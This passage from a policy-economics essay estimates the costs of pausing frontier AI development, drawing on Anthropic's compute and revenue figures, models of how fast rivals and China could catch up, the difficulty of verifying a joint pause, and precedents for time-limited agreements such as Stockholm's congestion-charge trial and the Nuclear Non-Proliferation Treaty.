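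It understates the loss most for new chips. In Zeoli's calculation, an H100 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and about $12,000 a year from the fourth year on, so a pause in the first year would have cost almost three times as much as one in the sixth. The first-year figure reflects the 2023 chip shortage, but a similar pattern may hold more widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that a new data centre typically earns back its initial cost within a few quarters, while older chips move to less demanding work. A company would lose the least money by scheduling a pause just before a new cluster arrives.

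### Moving the chips to other work

The two-thirds row in the table is close to Anthropic's position. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on computing power, and at least 66 percent of it went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent, and free users for most of the rest. Halting all training and research would therefore free a large share of the computing power. Customers would buy much of it, since Anthropic told investors that demand exceeds its available computing power.

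Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.38 billion in those six months and brought in $16.29 billion, or almost $7 for every dollar spent on serving. New customers would probably pay less than the average. But if the company moved a tenth of its research computing power, worth about $0.6 billion, to serving them and earned a quarter of the usual revenue per dollar, it would take in about $1 billion. A halt to training might therefore raise profits for a short time.

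The company could also give the chips to safety research, as in Gan's learn-then-replay plan. Whether this reduces the cost depends on how much computing power safety researchers can use well. A team that needs a few thousand chips to test a model for deception would gain little from a million.

Switching chips to other work also takes effort. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and software tuned for one kind runs badly on another. In an 11-day pause, engineers might not finish the switch until training is about to resume.

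For developers that rent chips, the cost of a pause depends on their contracts. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. A pause wouldn't increase these sums, but Anthropic would get less for its money. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more flexible. It costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-month pause, it would save about three months' rent, or $9.3 billion. But the pause would be harder to reverse, because Anthropic would lack those chips when it wanted to resume, and short-term replacements usually cost more.

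### Delayed revenue

A pause in training leaves existing products on sale, so the company loses only the extra revenue that the next model would have brought in. If the pause moves the company's whole growth path back by a fixed time, the total loss is:

lost revenue = length of delay × (revenue once growth levels off − revenue now)

Delayed revenue is the hard part to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. A three-month delay would cost $3.2 billion in revenue if quarterly revenue levelled off at $20 billion, and $83 billion if it levelled off at $100 billion. People who expect AI to transform the economy, many of whom also think a pause may be necessary, should therefore expect a pause to be expensive.

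The formula overstates the loss from a pause because it counts revenue rather than profit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. The formula also assumes that growth depends entirely on new models, although customers are still finding uses for existing ones. If rivals keep releasing models, however, the formula understates the loss, because some customers will switch and not return.

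Delayed revenue matters more to a company with large spending commitments. Anthropic's biggest contracts will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. The company has about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), enough to cover about 15 months at that average. It could afford a six-month pause, but a long one that stopped its growth would leave it unable to pay for its contracts.

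### Staff and what they know

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that, for a few models from GPT-3 to Google's Gemini Ultra, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs, hardware for 47 to 67 percent, and energy for only 2 to 6 percent. Wages continue during a pause, but the company loses only part of their value because many of the people who train models can also test them, fix security flaws or improve the training code.

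Losing staff during a pause may cost a company more than paying their wages. The people most likely to leave are those whose work has stopped and whom rivals most want to hire, such as engineers who have managed very large training runs. Much of their pay is in shares, so they have less reason to stay if investors think the pause has reduced the company's value.

These engineers know things that nobody has written down. They may remember which data mixtures failed, or recognise from a small change in a graph that a training run is about to go wrong. Skilled replacements need months to learn the company's systems, and the colleagues who teach them have less time for their own work. If the departing engineers join a rival, they also take some of the company's methods.

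Economists call the loss of practical knowledge during a slowdown "organisational forgetting". The best-known example is Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner, which Lanier Benkard studied in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). The labour needed for each plane fell as workers gained experience and rose again after Lockheed cut output. American nuclear weapons laboratories also lost some readiness during the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. An AI developer may lose less knowledge than an aircraft factory because it keeps its code and experiment records, and its staff continue to work with the models they have built. An 11-day pause should cause almost no such loss.

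Some people also leave because the work does not slow down. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the control of future AI systems, resigned in 2024 and said safety had taken second place to products. A pause could encourage people who share his concerns to stay, possibly including signatories of the 2026 employees' petition. A company might then lose some of its training engineers but keep more of its safety researchers, which would make the next model safer but slower to build. Pauses at AI developers have been too short and narrow to show whether they drive away more staff than they retain.

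### Stopping and restarting

Dixit and Pindyck also studied companies that suspend a project and may resume it later, with oil tankers as one of their examples. When freight rates are low, the owner can keep the ship running, scrap it, or lay it up in a harbour. Laying it up involves a cost of stopping (E), a monthly cost of upkeep (M) and a cost of restarting (R). Over a lay-up of T months, the average monthly cost is:

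M + (E + R) / T

The cost of stopping and restarting therefore matters most for short pauses. If it totals $100 million, it adds about $277 million a month to the cost of an 11-day pause but only $17 million a month to that of a six-month one. Several short pauses can cost more than a single pause of the same total length.

When prices are uncertain, these costs also make owners slow to take ships out of service or return them. An owner puts up with small losses before laying up a ship, because rates may recover soon. Once the ship is in harbour, the owner waits until rates are well above break-even before paying to bring it back. The larger R is, the longer the ship stays in harbour.

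For an AI developer, the mechanical part of R is very small. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Training software regularly saves progress so that engineers can restart from the last saved point. After a long pause, the team also has to reassemble and check the hardware. The company's methods may also have improved so much that it is better to abandon a half-finished run and lose the computing power already used on it.

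The low restart cost makes a pause cheaper, but it also gives an AI company less financial reason than the owner of a laid-up tanker to stay stopped once it sees an opportunity. The shipowner also gives up little income, because owners lay up tankers when few people want to ship oil, while an AI company may pause for safety when its chips could earn record rents.

### The whole bill

The next table combines these items, in billions of dollars, for a developer with the $40 billion cluster. The figures are based on a four-year chip life and a halt to the training and research that normally use two-thirds of the chips. The last column is calculated assuming the company moves three-quarters of the idled chips to other work that is worth what those chips cost to own.

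The other inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration. The company has 2,000 research staff who cost $1 million a year each. In a six-month pause, it loses half the value of their work and 200 more staff leave than usual, each of whom costs a year's pay to replace. Electricity for the whole cluster costs $50 million a month. The next model would have brought in $1 billion a month, of which the company would have kept 66 percent. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $1.7 billion a month between the second and third quarters of 2026, so the $1 billion figure implies that somewhat more than half of such an increase depends on a new model.

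| Item | 11 days, chips idle | Six months, chips idle | Six months, most chips moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost chip life | 0.20 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| Lost staff work | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Extra departures | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stopping and restarting | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Delayed revenue, after costs | 0.24 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Electricity saved | −0.01 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.56 | 7.89 | 5.54 |

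Lost chip life and delayed revenue are separate losses, because the company still needs the same amount of chip time to train the model later. Adding the rent the idle chips could have earned would count the lost chip life twice.

Delayed revenue is the largest item in every column, and moving the chips to other work does not reduce it. A developer can keep nearly all its hardware busy and still face a large cost. If the next model would bring in only $200 million a month, the total in the last column falls to about $2.4 billion.

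The pause costs about $1.3 billion a month if the chips stand idle and $0.9 billion if most of them move to other work. Money lost in earlier months should not affect the decision to continue, since ending the pause does not bring it back. Each month the company has to decide whether what it expects to learn next is worth that month's cost.

A company and the public may disagree about whether to extend a pause. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the next model is dangerous, and that another month of tests, at a cost of $0.9 billion, would add 5 percentage points to the chance of discovering the danger. Leaving aside the model's benefits, the extra month is worthwhile only if the damage avoided exceeds $1.8 trillion. Some investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and shareholders cannot lose more than the whole value of their company. At these odds, a company of that size would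 resume development on financial grounds, even if a catastrophe would cost the public many times more than it would cost shareholders. The company would have this incentive to end the pause early even without a rival.

### A high estimate for a two-year pause

An investor who writes as Bayesian Investor produced a much larger figure in 2026 by modelling how an international pause would affect share prices. In the scenario, an international agency restricts powerful data centres for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls 90 percent, and AI capabilities advance at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. The S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately falls 27.8 percent, a loss of about $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6 percent after a year. Frontier AI companies lose 69 percent of their value, and chipmakers lose 56 percent.

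The result depends on very high expectations of AI. Without a pause, AI revenue grows from $350 billion in 2025 to about $200 trillion in 2040, and markets expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by then. The author calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary" and gives results for several alternatives. If AI is less central to the economy and depends less on new training runs, the immediate fall is 18.9 percent.

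Little of the loss comes from the pause itself. A four-year pause lowers the index by 29.6 percent, and a one-year pause lowers it by almost as much, 27.5 percent. Most of the loss comes from the model's assumption that regulation continues after 2030 and holds AI progress to half its unrestricted rate. Less than half a percent of the undiscounted revenue that AI companies lose by 2040 falls in 2028 and 2029. The loss would be much smaller if development returned to full speed after a pause, although investors might not expect that.

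The model is also internally inconsistent. It calculates that AI companies lose about $840 trillion in value, more than eleven times its assumed value for the whole index before the pause, yet it forecasts a far smaller fall in share prices. The detailed percentages therefore deserve little confidence.

A fall in share prices also doesn't measure the loss to society, because share prices reflect expected profits and leave out any reduction in danger. It would still affect politics, since many voters have savings in shares. The author expects "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", but also expects voters worried about their jobs to push to keep it strong. The author thought even a debate about a pause might lower prices within a year, and was already selling 1 to 2 percent of their AI shares each week for that reason.

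## The cost of letting rivals catch up

A developer that ends a pause still has its chips, models and staff, but it may struggle to regain its lead because its rivals keep the progress they made in the meantime. Suppose a company is two months ahead and stops for six months while its rivals carry on at the same speed. It restarts four months behind. Going back to its old speed only stops the gap from growing, so to lead again it has to move faster than its rivals.

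How much a leader loses by pausing depends on the size of its lead and how fast rivals can close it. Several groups have estimated current leads, but estimates of catch-up time rest only on models and informed guesses.

### Current leads

The top American AI companies are close in capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on the index from OpenAI at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later with o3. Some gaps last longer. By Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic matched OpenAI's GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about three and a half months after GPT-5 came out.

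China is further behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and DW (2026) described China as lagging by "just a few months". The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with earlier American models in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, while the ECI accounts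 for how hard each benchmark is, so the ECI is probably the better guide to general ability.

Other reports measure the gap in performance rather than time. Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That figure doesn't convert directly into months, because a small difference on a hard test may take a long time to close.

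Most estimates of the lead in months measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader considering a pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Extending recent Chinese trends, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch in April 2026. Anthropic's staff apparently had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the launch, so public release dates may also understate the lead.

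Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this gap partly overlaps with the one between Chinese and American models. It also suggests how soon a capability that closed developers hold back could become available to everyone. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the frontier would take almost seven months to gain at its recent pace of 14 points a year. The four-month and seven-month figures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps when companies release new models.

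| Comparison | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Top American companies | Weeks to about four months | Time between releases with similar or record scores |
| United States and China, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months (range 4–14) | Average lag on the ECI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | About 8 months | Lag on a government test suite |
| Kimi K3 (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 months | Lag on the ECI |
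| China and Mythos Preview (scaling01) | 8.6–11 months | Forecast time to reach a fixed level |
| Open and closed models (Epoch AI) | 4 months | Average lag on the ECI in 2026 |

### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because much Chinese progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Anthropic also says China is close because of distillation, along with evasion of American export controls on chips. It thinks stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

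Gan builds on the same idea in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his model a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, and a stays constant, the catch-up time is:

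T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

If the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with diffusion supplying about 80 percent of its progress, the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months. The table shows the gap over that year, measured in months of progress at the follower's earlier rate.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
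| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. Closing the rest takes another six months because the follower has to do most of the work itself.

Gan's full model also includes growing computing power and AI that speeds up research. In this version, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Gan chose these percentages to reproduce the AI Futures Project's lag and catch-up time, so the model is not independent evidence that China would need a year to catch up.

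The 12-month catch-up estimate depends heavily on the follower making little progress on its own. In the calibration, the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of its computing power. That looks low for a country whose companies can train a model like Kimi K3. If diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's progress, catch-up takes 9.1 months, and at 41 percent it takes 7.6. A follower that keeps pace without any diffusion catches up in six months, the same as its lag. The forecast of 8.6 to 11 months for reaching Mythos Preview falls in the middle of this range, but it assumes that Chinese developers can keep learning from an American frontier that is still advancing.

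A weak follower also makes it easier for the leader to recover. In Gan's calibration, a leader that stops for 36 months while the follower races loses its lead temporarily, but after restarting it is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, in month 39.6. It recovers because it has far more computing power than when it stopped and does research much faster than the follower. If this calibration is right, the main worry is what the follower could do with a temporary lead. If the follower is nearly as strong as the leader, there is much less reason to expect a recovery.

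Slowing down is less risky than stopping. The leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, keeping that pace takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 percent at full speed. At that minimum, however, the lead shrinks almost to nothing, and the leader has no time to react if the follower is faster than expected.

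Governments can also lengthen the catch-up time. Better security at American companies would slow diffusion, and halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Export controls would slow the follower's own research, and cutting its speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months. The AI Futures Project argues that security at American companies is currently so weak that, if they race, China could get their best models soon after they build them. On that view, a pause that companies use to improve security could leave them with a larger lead later.

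### The clock in a joint pause

If both countries pause and comply, neither falls behind. In Gan's scenario, a joint pause of 24 months with continued safety research lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. This result assumes that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other's programme. If the other country still completes its programme, with less safety research, the risk is 79 percent.

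A joint pause becomes more vulnerable to cheating over time because computing power keeps growing while both countries comply. A country that breaks the agreement in the second year has much more computing power for a secret programme than it would have had at the start. The gap in capability has not changed, but the follower can close it faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months by month 24, which leaves the leader less time to discover the programme and respond.

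Gan uses a game to work out when this ends the agreement. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors find the secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

Inspectors make an average of m findings per month and have w months to find a secret programme before it succeeds. Cheating leaves a country no better off only if m is at least 0.383/w. The 0.383 is ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)], which measures how tempting it is to cheat. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

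| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Because racing has a payoff of 1.0, both countries would refuse the agreement by month 24. The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the burden of policing the pause exceeds its value to them.

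This low standard of policing gives inspectors only a 32 percent chance of finding a secret programme in time, just enough to make cheating no better than complying. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that wanted better odds of detection would need more monitoring, which would make the agreement too expensive sooner.

The date also changes a great deal with the inputs:

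| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would accept the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never accept it |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
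| The leader's own secret programme would also speed up | 12.4 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing power | They never accept it |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. In the example, it cuts the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which lets each country accept a window as short as 5.44 months.

Equal computing power has the opposite effect. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months from the start, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement becomes possible again if monitoring costs half as much. Two countries that are also equal in capability never accept the pause if a secret lead of six months would be enough to decide the contest. If it would take a 12-month lead, they accept the pause until month 12.4.

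Gan says he had no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also invented. The game also uses milder risks than his own scenario. With the scenario's risks, restarting the race is at first so dangerous that neither country would believe the other's threat to do it, and the agreement is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The month figures therefore poorly predict how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effect is more reliable, with a joint pause becoming harder to police if chips keep accumulating and nothing else improves.

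### Plan A and its five-year pause

The time a slowdown gives rivals to catch up is a serious problem for Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls joint regulation with China the plan's "linchpin", because American analysts in the scenario expect China to continue if the United States slows down alone.

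Both countries would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies would train models only in audited clusters and publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". This openness should make monitoring cheaper, which is one of the changes that extend Gan's clock. But it also speeds up diffusion before the pause, so the two countries may be closer in capability when the pause begins.

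Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. Even with cheap monitoring, the agreement in that example lasts no more than 31.8 months, partly because Gan models a pause of only 36 months. Plan A would probably also need to limit the growth of computing power. If the stock of chips did not grow, a secret programme in the fifth year would have no more computing power than one in the first.

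### The overhang objection

Even if everyone honours a pause, overhang may cause progress to jump when development resumes, cancelling part of the delay. The AI Futures Project accepts this, calling unused computing power "dry tinder" and warning that the end of an international agreement could set off a very fast advance. Companies might also prepare training data during the pause, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

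Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how much of the delay from a pause remains. The table shows what happens if a developer pauses at the start of his 18-month scenario and then goes at full speed to the scenario's final milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts.

| Length of pause, in months | Time needed afterwards | Total time | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
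| 6 | 14.4 | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 30.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 39.6 | 21.6 |

A year's pause delays the final milestone by only about five months, so the objection is correct about calendar time, at least if computing power keeps growing as fast as Gan assumes. Describing a 12-month pause as 12 more months before superintelligence probably overstates its effect.

One reply is that companies may buy fewer chips during a pause, because they have less money if new products arrive late and investors may become more cautious. If computing power grew at half its usual rate during the 12-month pause and then returned to its normal rate, the net delay would be 8.4 months. If it did not grow at all during the pause, the net delay would be the full 12 months. Gan leaves this effect out of his model but recognises that a pause could change investment.

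The reply works better for long pauses than for short ones. Companies order chips and data centres well ahead, so a halt of a few weeks would hardly affect deliveries. If companies switch the chips to serving customers, the extra income may even give them more reason to buy. Governments that want to prevent an overhang would have to restrict chips directly. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that the two countries aren't left with a large stock of chips to race with if the agreement collapses.

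Faster progress after a pause leaves safety researchers less time later, but it does not erase what they learned during the pause. If a developer pauses for 12 months but keeps its usual amount of safety research, it reaches the final milestone with 23.2 months of safety work instead of 18. In Gan's model, this lowers the danger of the last steps by about a third. If the developer moves its research computing power to safety during the pause, safety work goes 2.2 times as fast. It then reaches that milestone with the equivalent of 37 months of safety work, and the danger falls by about four-fifths.

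These figures assume that safety knowledge does not go out of date and that rapid steps are no more dangerous than slow ones. A developer can reduce the danger of rapid steps by restarting gradually and giving the extra computing power to safety work, as in the learn-then-replay plan.

Overhang and competitive loss also partly offset each other, so supporters of a pause can't count on both a full delay and a quick recovery. A leader that pauses alone can regain its position because it restarts with more chips, but those chips also cancel some of the delay. If it bought no chips during the pause, more of the delay would remain, but it would have a harder time catching up with its rivals.

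### How long a pause can be and still cost little

A single company can pause only briefly before its rivals catch up. When Gan's formula is applied to companies, a rival with equal computing power closes a two-month lead in about 1.8 months and a three-month lead in about 2.6 months. Fading diffusion adds no extra time because the rival does its own research. On these estimates, "low-cost" is a defensible description of a halt of two to four weeks. A six-week halt would use up most of a two-month lead, and a company that is level with its rivals would start to fall behind on the first day.

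If American companies pause together while China continues, they can stop for about three months without losing most of their lead. With a six-month lead and strong diffusion, they would still be 3.5 months ahead. A six-month pause would leave them less than two months ahead, which is a large loss, and a year would probably use up the whole lead. Even three months is risky if diffusion matters less than Gan assumes, because the lead over Kimi K3 was only four or five months.

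A joint pause with China can last longer than a unilateral one because neither side has to give up its position. *The scramble*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests an interim agreement that would allow about three months to negotiate a better one. Growth in computing power would matter little over that period. A joint pause of up to about a year is defensible if inspectors can check compliance cheaply and both countries can restart within weeks. It is harder to defend if the countries have equal computing power, because in that case Gan's example does not support even the first month at the assumed monitoring cost. Beyond about 18 months, the case for a pause depends on matched safety research, cheaper inspection or limits on chips, and the cost of those measures should be counted as part of the cost of the pause.

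## How time limits and exit clauses affect adoption

Companies and countries that would have to accept a pause do not know beforehand how much they will lose. Supporters of reversible pauses expect a time limit to make these companies and countries more willing to agree, because they could see what happens and then decide whether to continue. Economists have worked out when this reasoning holds, and there is some evidence from city politics, legislation and treaties, but much less from AI.

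### Why likely losers may accept a trial

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) explains why voters reject reforms that most of them would later support. In its example, 40 percent of people work in industries that a trade reform would help, and each would gain 0.2. The other 60 percent work in industries that would shrink. A third of them would move to better jobs and also gain 0.2, while the rest would lose 0.2. The reform would therefore leave 60 percent of the population better off. But nobody in the shrinking industries knows who will manage to move, so each worker there expects to lose about 0.067 on average. They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 to 40.

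Voters can repeal a reform that turns out badly, but they never learn what they missed by rejecting a good one. Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business owners, who later defended the policy.

In this example, a trial would not solve the problem if a majority decided whether to continue the reform. Workers in the shrinking industries could predict that the 60 percent who gained would vote to keep it, so they would oppose the trial too. They would be more willing to accept a trial if each of them could leave individually. A worker who could opt out after a year would lose 0.067 on average in that year and gain 0.067 on average in every later year, because only the winners would stay. A treaty with a withdrawal clause offers countries a similar choice. Such a clause would also make an AI pause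 fragile, since one major developer's departure could end the pause for everyone.

A trial is more attractive when nobody knows whether the measure is good overall. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled economic reform in Eastern Europe, where governments were uncertain about both the total effect and who would benefit. They found that gradual reforms may be easier to start than a single large one, because people more readily accept a first step that they can reverse if it goes badly.

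Suppose a government proposes a ten-year rule that slows frontier AI development. A company thinks it is equally likely to gain 4 units a year from the rule, perhaps because customers trust AI more, or to lose 6 units a year. It expects to lose 1 unit a year on average, or 10 over the term, so it opposes the rule.

Now suppose the government offers a one-year trial that will show which case is true. The company still expects to lose 1 during the trial. If the rule works well, it continues for nine more years and brings the company 36; otherwise, it lapses. The trial's expected value is −1 + 0.5 × 36 = 17, so the company accepts.

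This calculation assumes that a harmful rule really would lapse. The table shows how the value of the trial changes if the company doubts that.

| Chance that a harmful rule continues anyway | Value of the trial to the company |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17.0 |
| 25% | 10.25 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 75% | −3.25 |
| 100% | −10.0 |

The company refuses the trial if it puts this chance above about 63 percent. Some temporary bans have become permanent, so the worry is reasonable. The company also refuses if the trial is too short to reveal anything, because it would lose 1 and gain nothing. And if the company would lose its lead during the trial and valued that lead at more than 17, it would refuse even with a guarantee that a harmful rule would lapse.

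Time limits also affect how much people invest in adapting to a rule. In an earlier version of *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1993) add that gradual reform can become harder to reverse because it encourages people to invest in the new arrangements. A short AI pause is unlikely to have this effect. Safety auditors might build businesses around a lasting rule, but a company that expects a pause to end in six months has more reason to wait it out.

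### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm ran the best-known trial of this kind. From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed a ring around the city centre on weekdays, up to 60 kronor a day. The city then switched the charge off. Residents voted on 17 September on whether to bring it back, after living with the charge for seven months and without it for several weeks.

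Traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth during the trial, and most of the lost traffic came back afterwards. Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and colleagues traced public opinion on the charge in *The Stockholm congestion charges – 5 years on* (2012). Just before the trial, 36 percent of residents with an opinion said they would vote for the charge. In the referendum, 53 percent of non-blank votes were for it. The charge returned in August 2007, and by the end of that year support had reached about two-thirds.

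Voters elsewhere who had to decide before trying a congestion charge were much less supportive. In Edinburgh 74 percent rejected one in 2005, and in Greater Manchester 79 percent did in 2008. These results fit Fernandez and Rodrik's account of voters who reject a reform they might have come to like.

However, Stockholm's residents did not choose the trial. The Social Democrats had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce a charge, but agreed to a trial because the Green Party made it a condition for supporting their national government. The time limit may have made that deal easier for the Social Democrats, but it did not win over the public before the trial began. Stockholm's trial therefore resembles the trade reforms that became popular only after governments imposed them.

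It is also unclear how much of the later support came from the charge being temporary. Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013 without a trial, and opinion there became more favourable too, although 57 percent voted against it in 2014. People may get used to a charge once it exists. Stockholm had also added bus services before its trial. Most voters in the surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums still opposed the charge.

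An AI pause would have a harder time winning people over in this way. Drivers could see the emptier streets every day, but nobody would see a disaster that a pause prevented. The delayed products and lost revenue would be much easier to notice.

### Laws that expire

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that supporters of a law with an expiry date may face less opposition at first, but have to win again at each renewal. He considers temporary laws especially suitable for newly recognised risks, because legislators know little when they first act and can use what they learn later. An expiry date also protects against a law passed in panic. Gersen supports his case with theory and historical examples, but does not measure whether temporary bills pass more often than permanent ones.

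An expiry date made the 2001 US tax cuts easier to pass. Under Senate rules, opponents can force a 60-vote requirement on a budget reconciliation bill if it adds to deficits beyond the period the budget covers. Republicans wrote the cuts to expire after 2010, and the final bill passed the Senate with 58 votes. The expiry date helped by avoiding the 60-vote requirement, without anyone having to change their mind about the policy.

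In 2001, some members of Congress insisted on expiry dates for new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act before they would support it. This is closer to what advocates of an AI pause hope for, because the time limit answered the objections of reluctant members.

### Treaties with a limited term

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements for *The Continent of International Law* (2016). She recorded how long each agreement lasted and how members could leave, and compared these terms with the problems the governments faced. Governments were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were uncertain about its future effects.

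*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) describes how a time limit resolved a disagreement over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. West Germany and Italy were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how it would affect their security and nuclear industries. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

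This is good evidence that a time limit can bring in reluctant countries. Koremenos's larger sample cannot show how often that happens, because it includes only concluded agreements and leaves out any talks that failed even though negotiators offered a time limit.

### How an agreement to limit AI could end

Finke arrived at his proposed five-year limit on AI training by comparing several ways to end an agreement. He rates each on whether it tracks the real danger, whether countries can verify that its condition has been met, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

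| What ends or relaxes the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves countries free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

A fixed date is easy to agree on because everyone can tell when it has arrived. But the danger may not have decreased by then, so Finke treats the date only as a stopgap.

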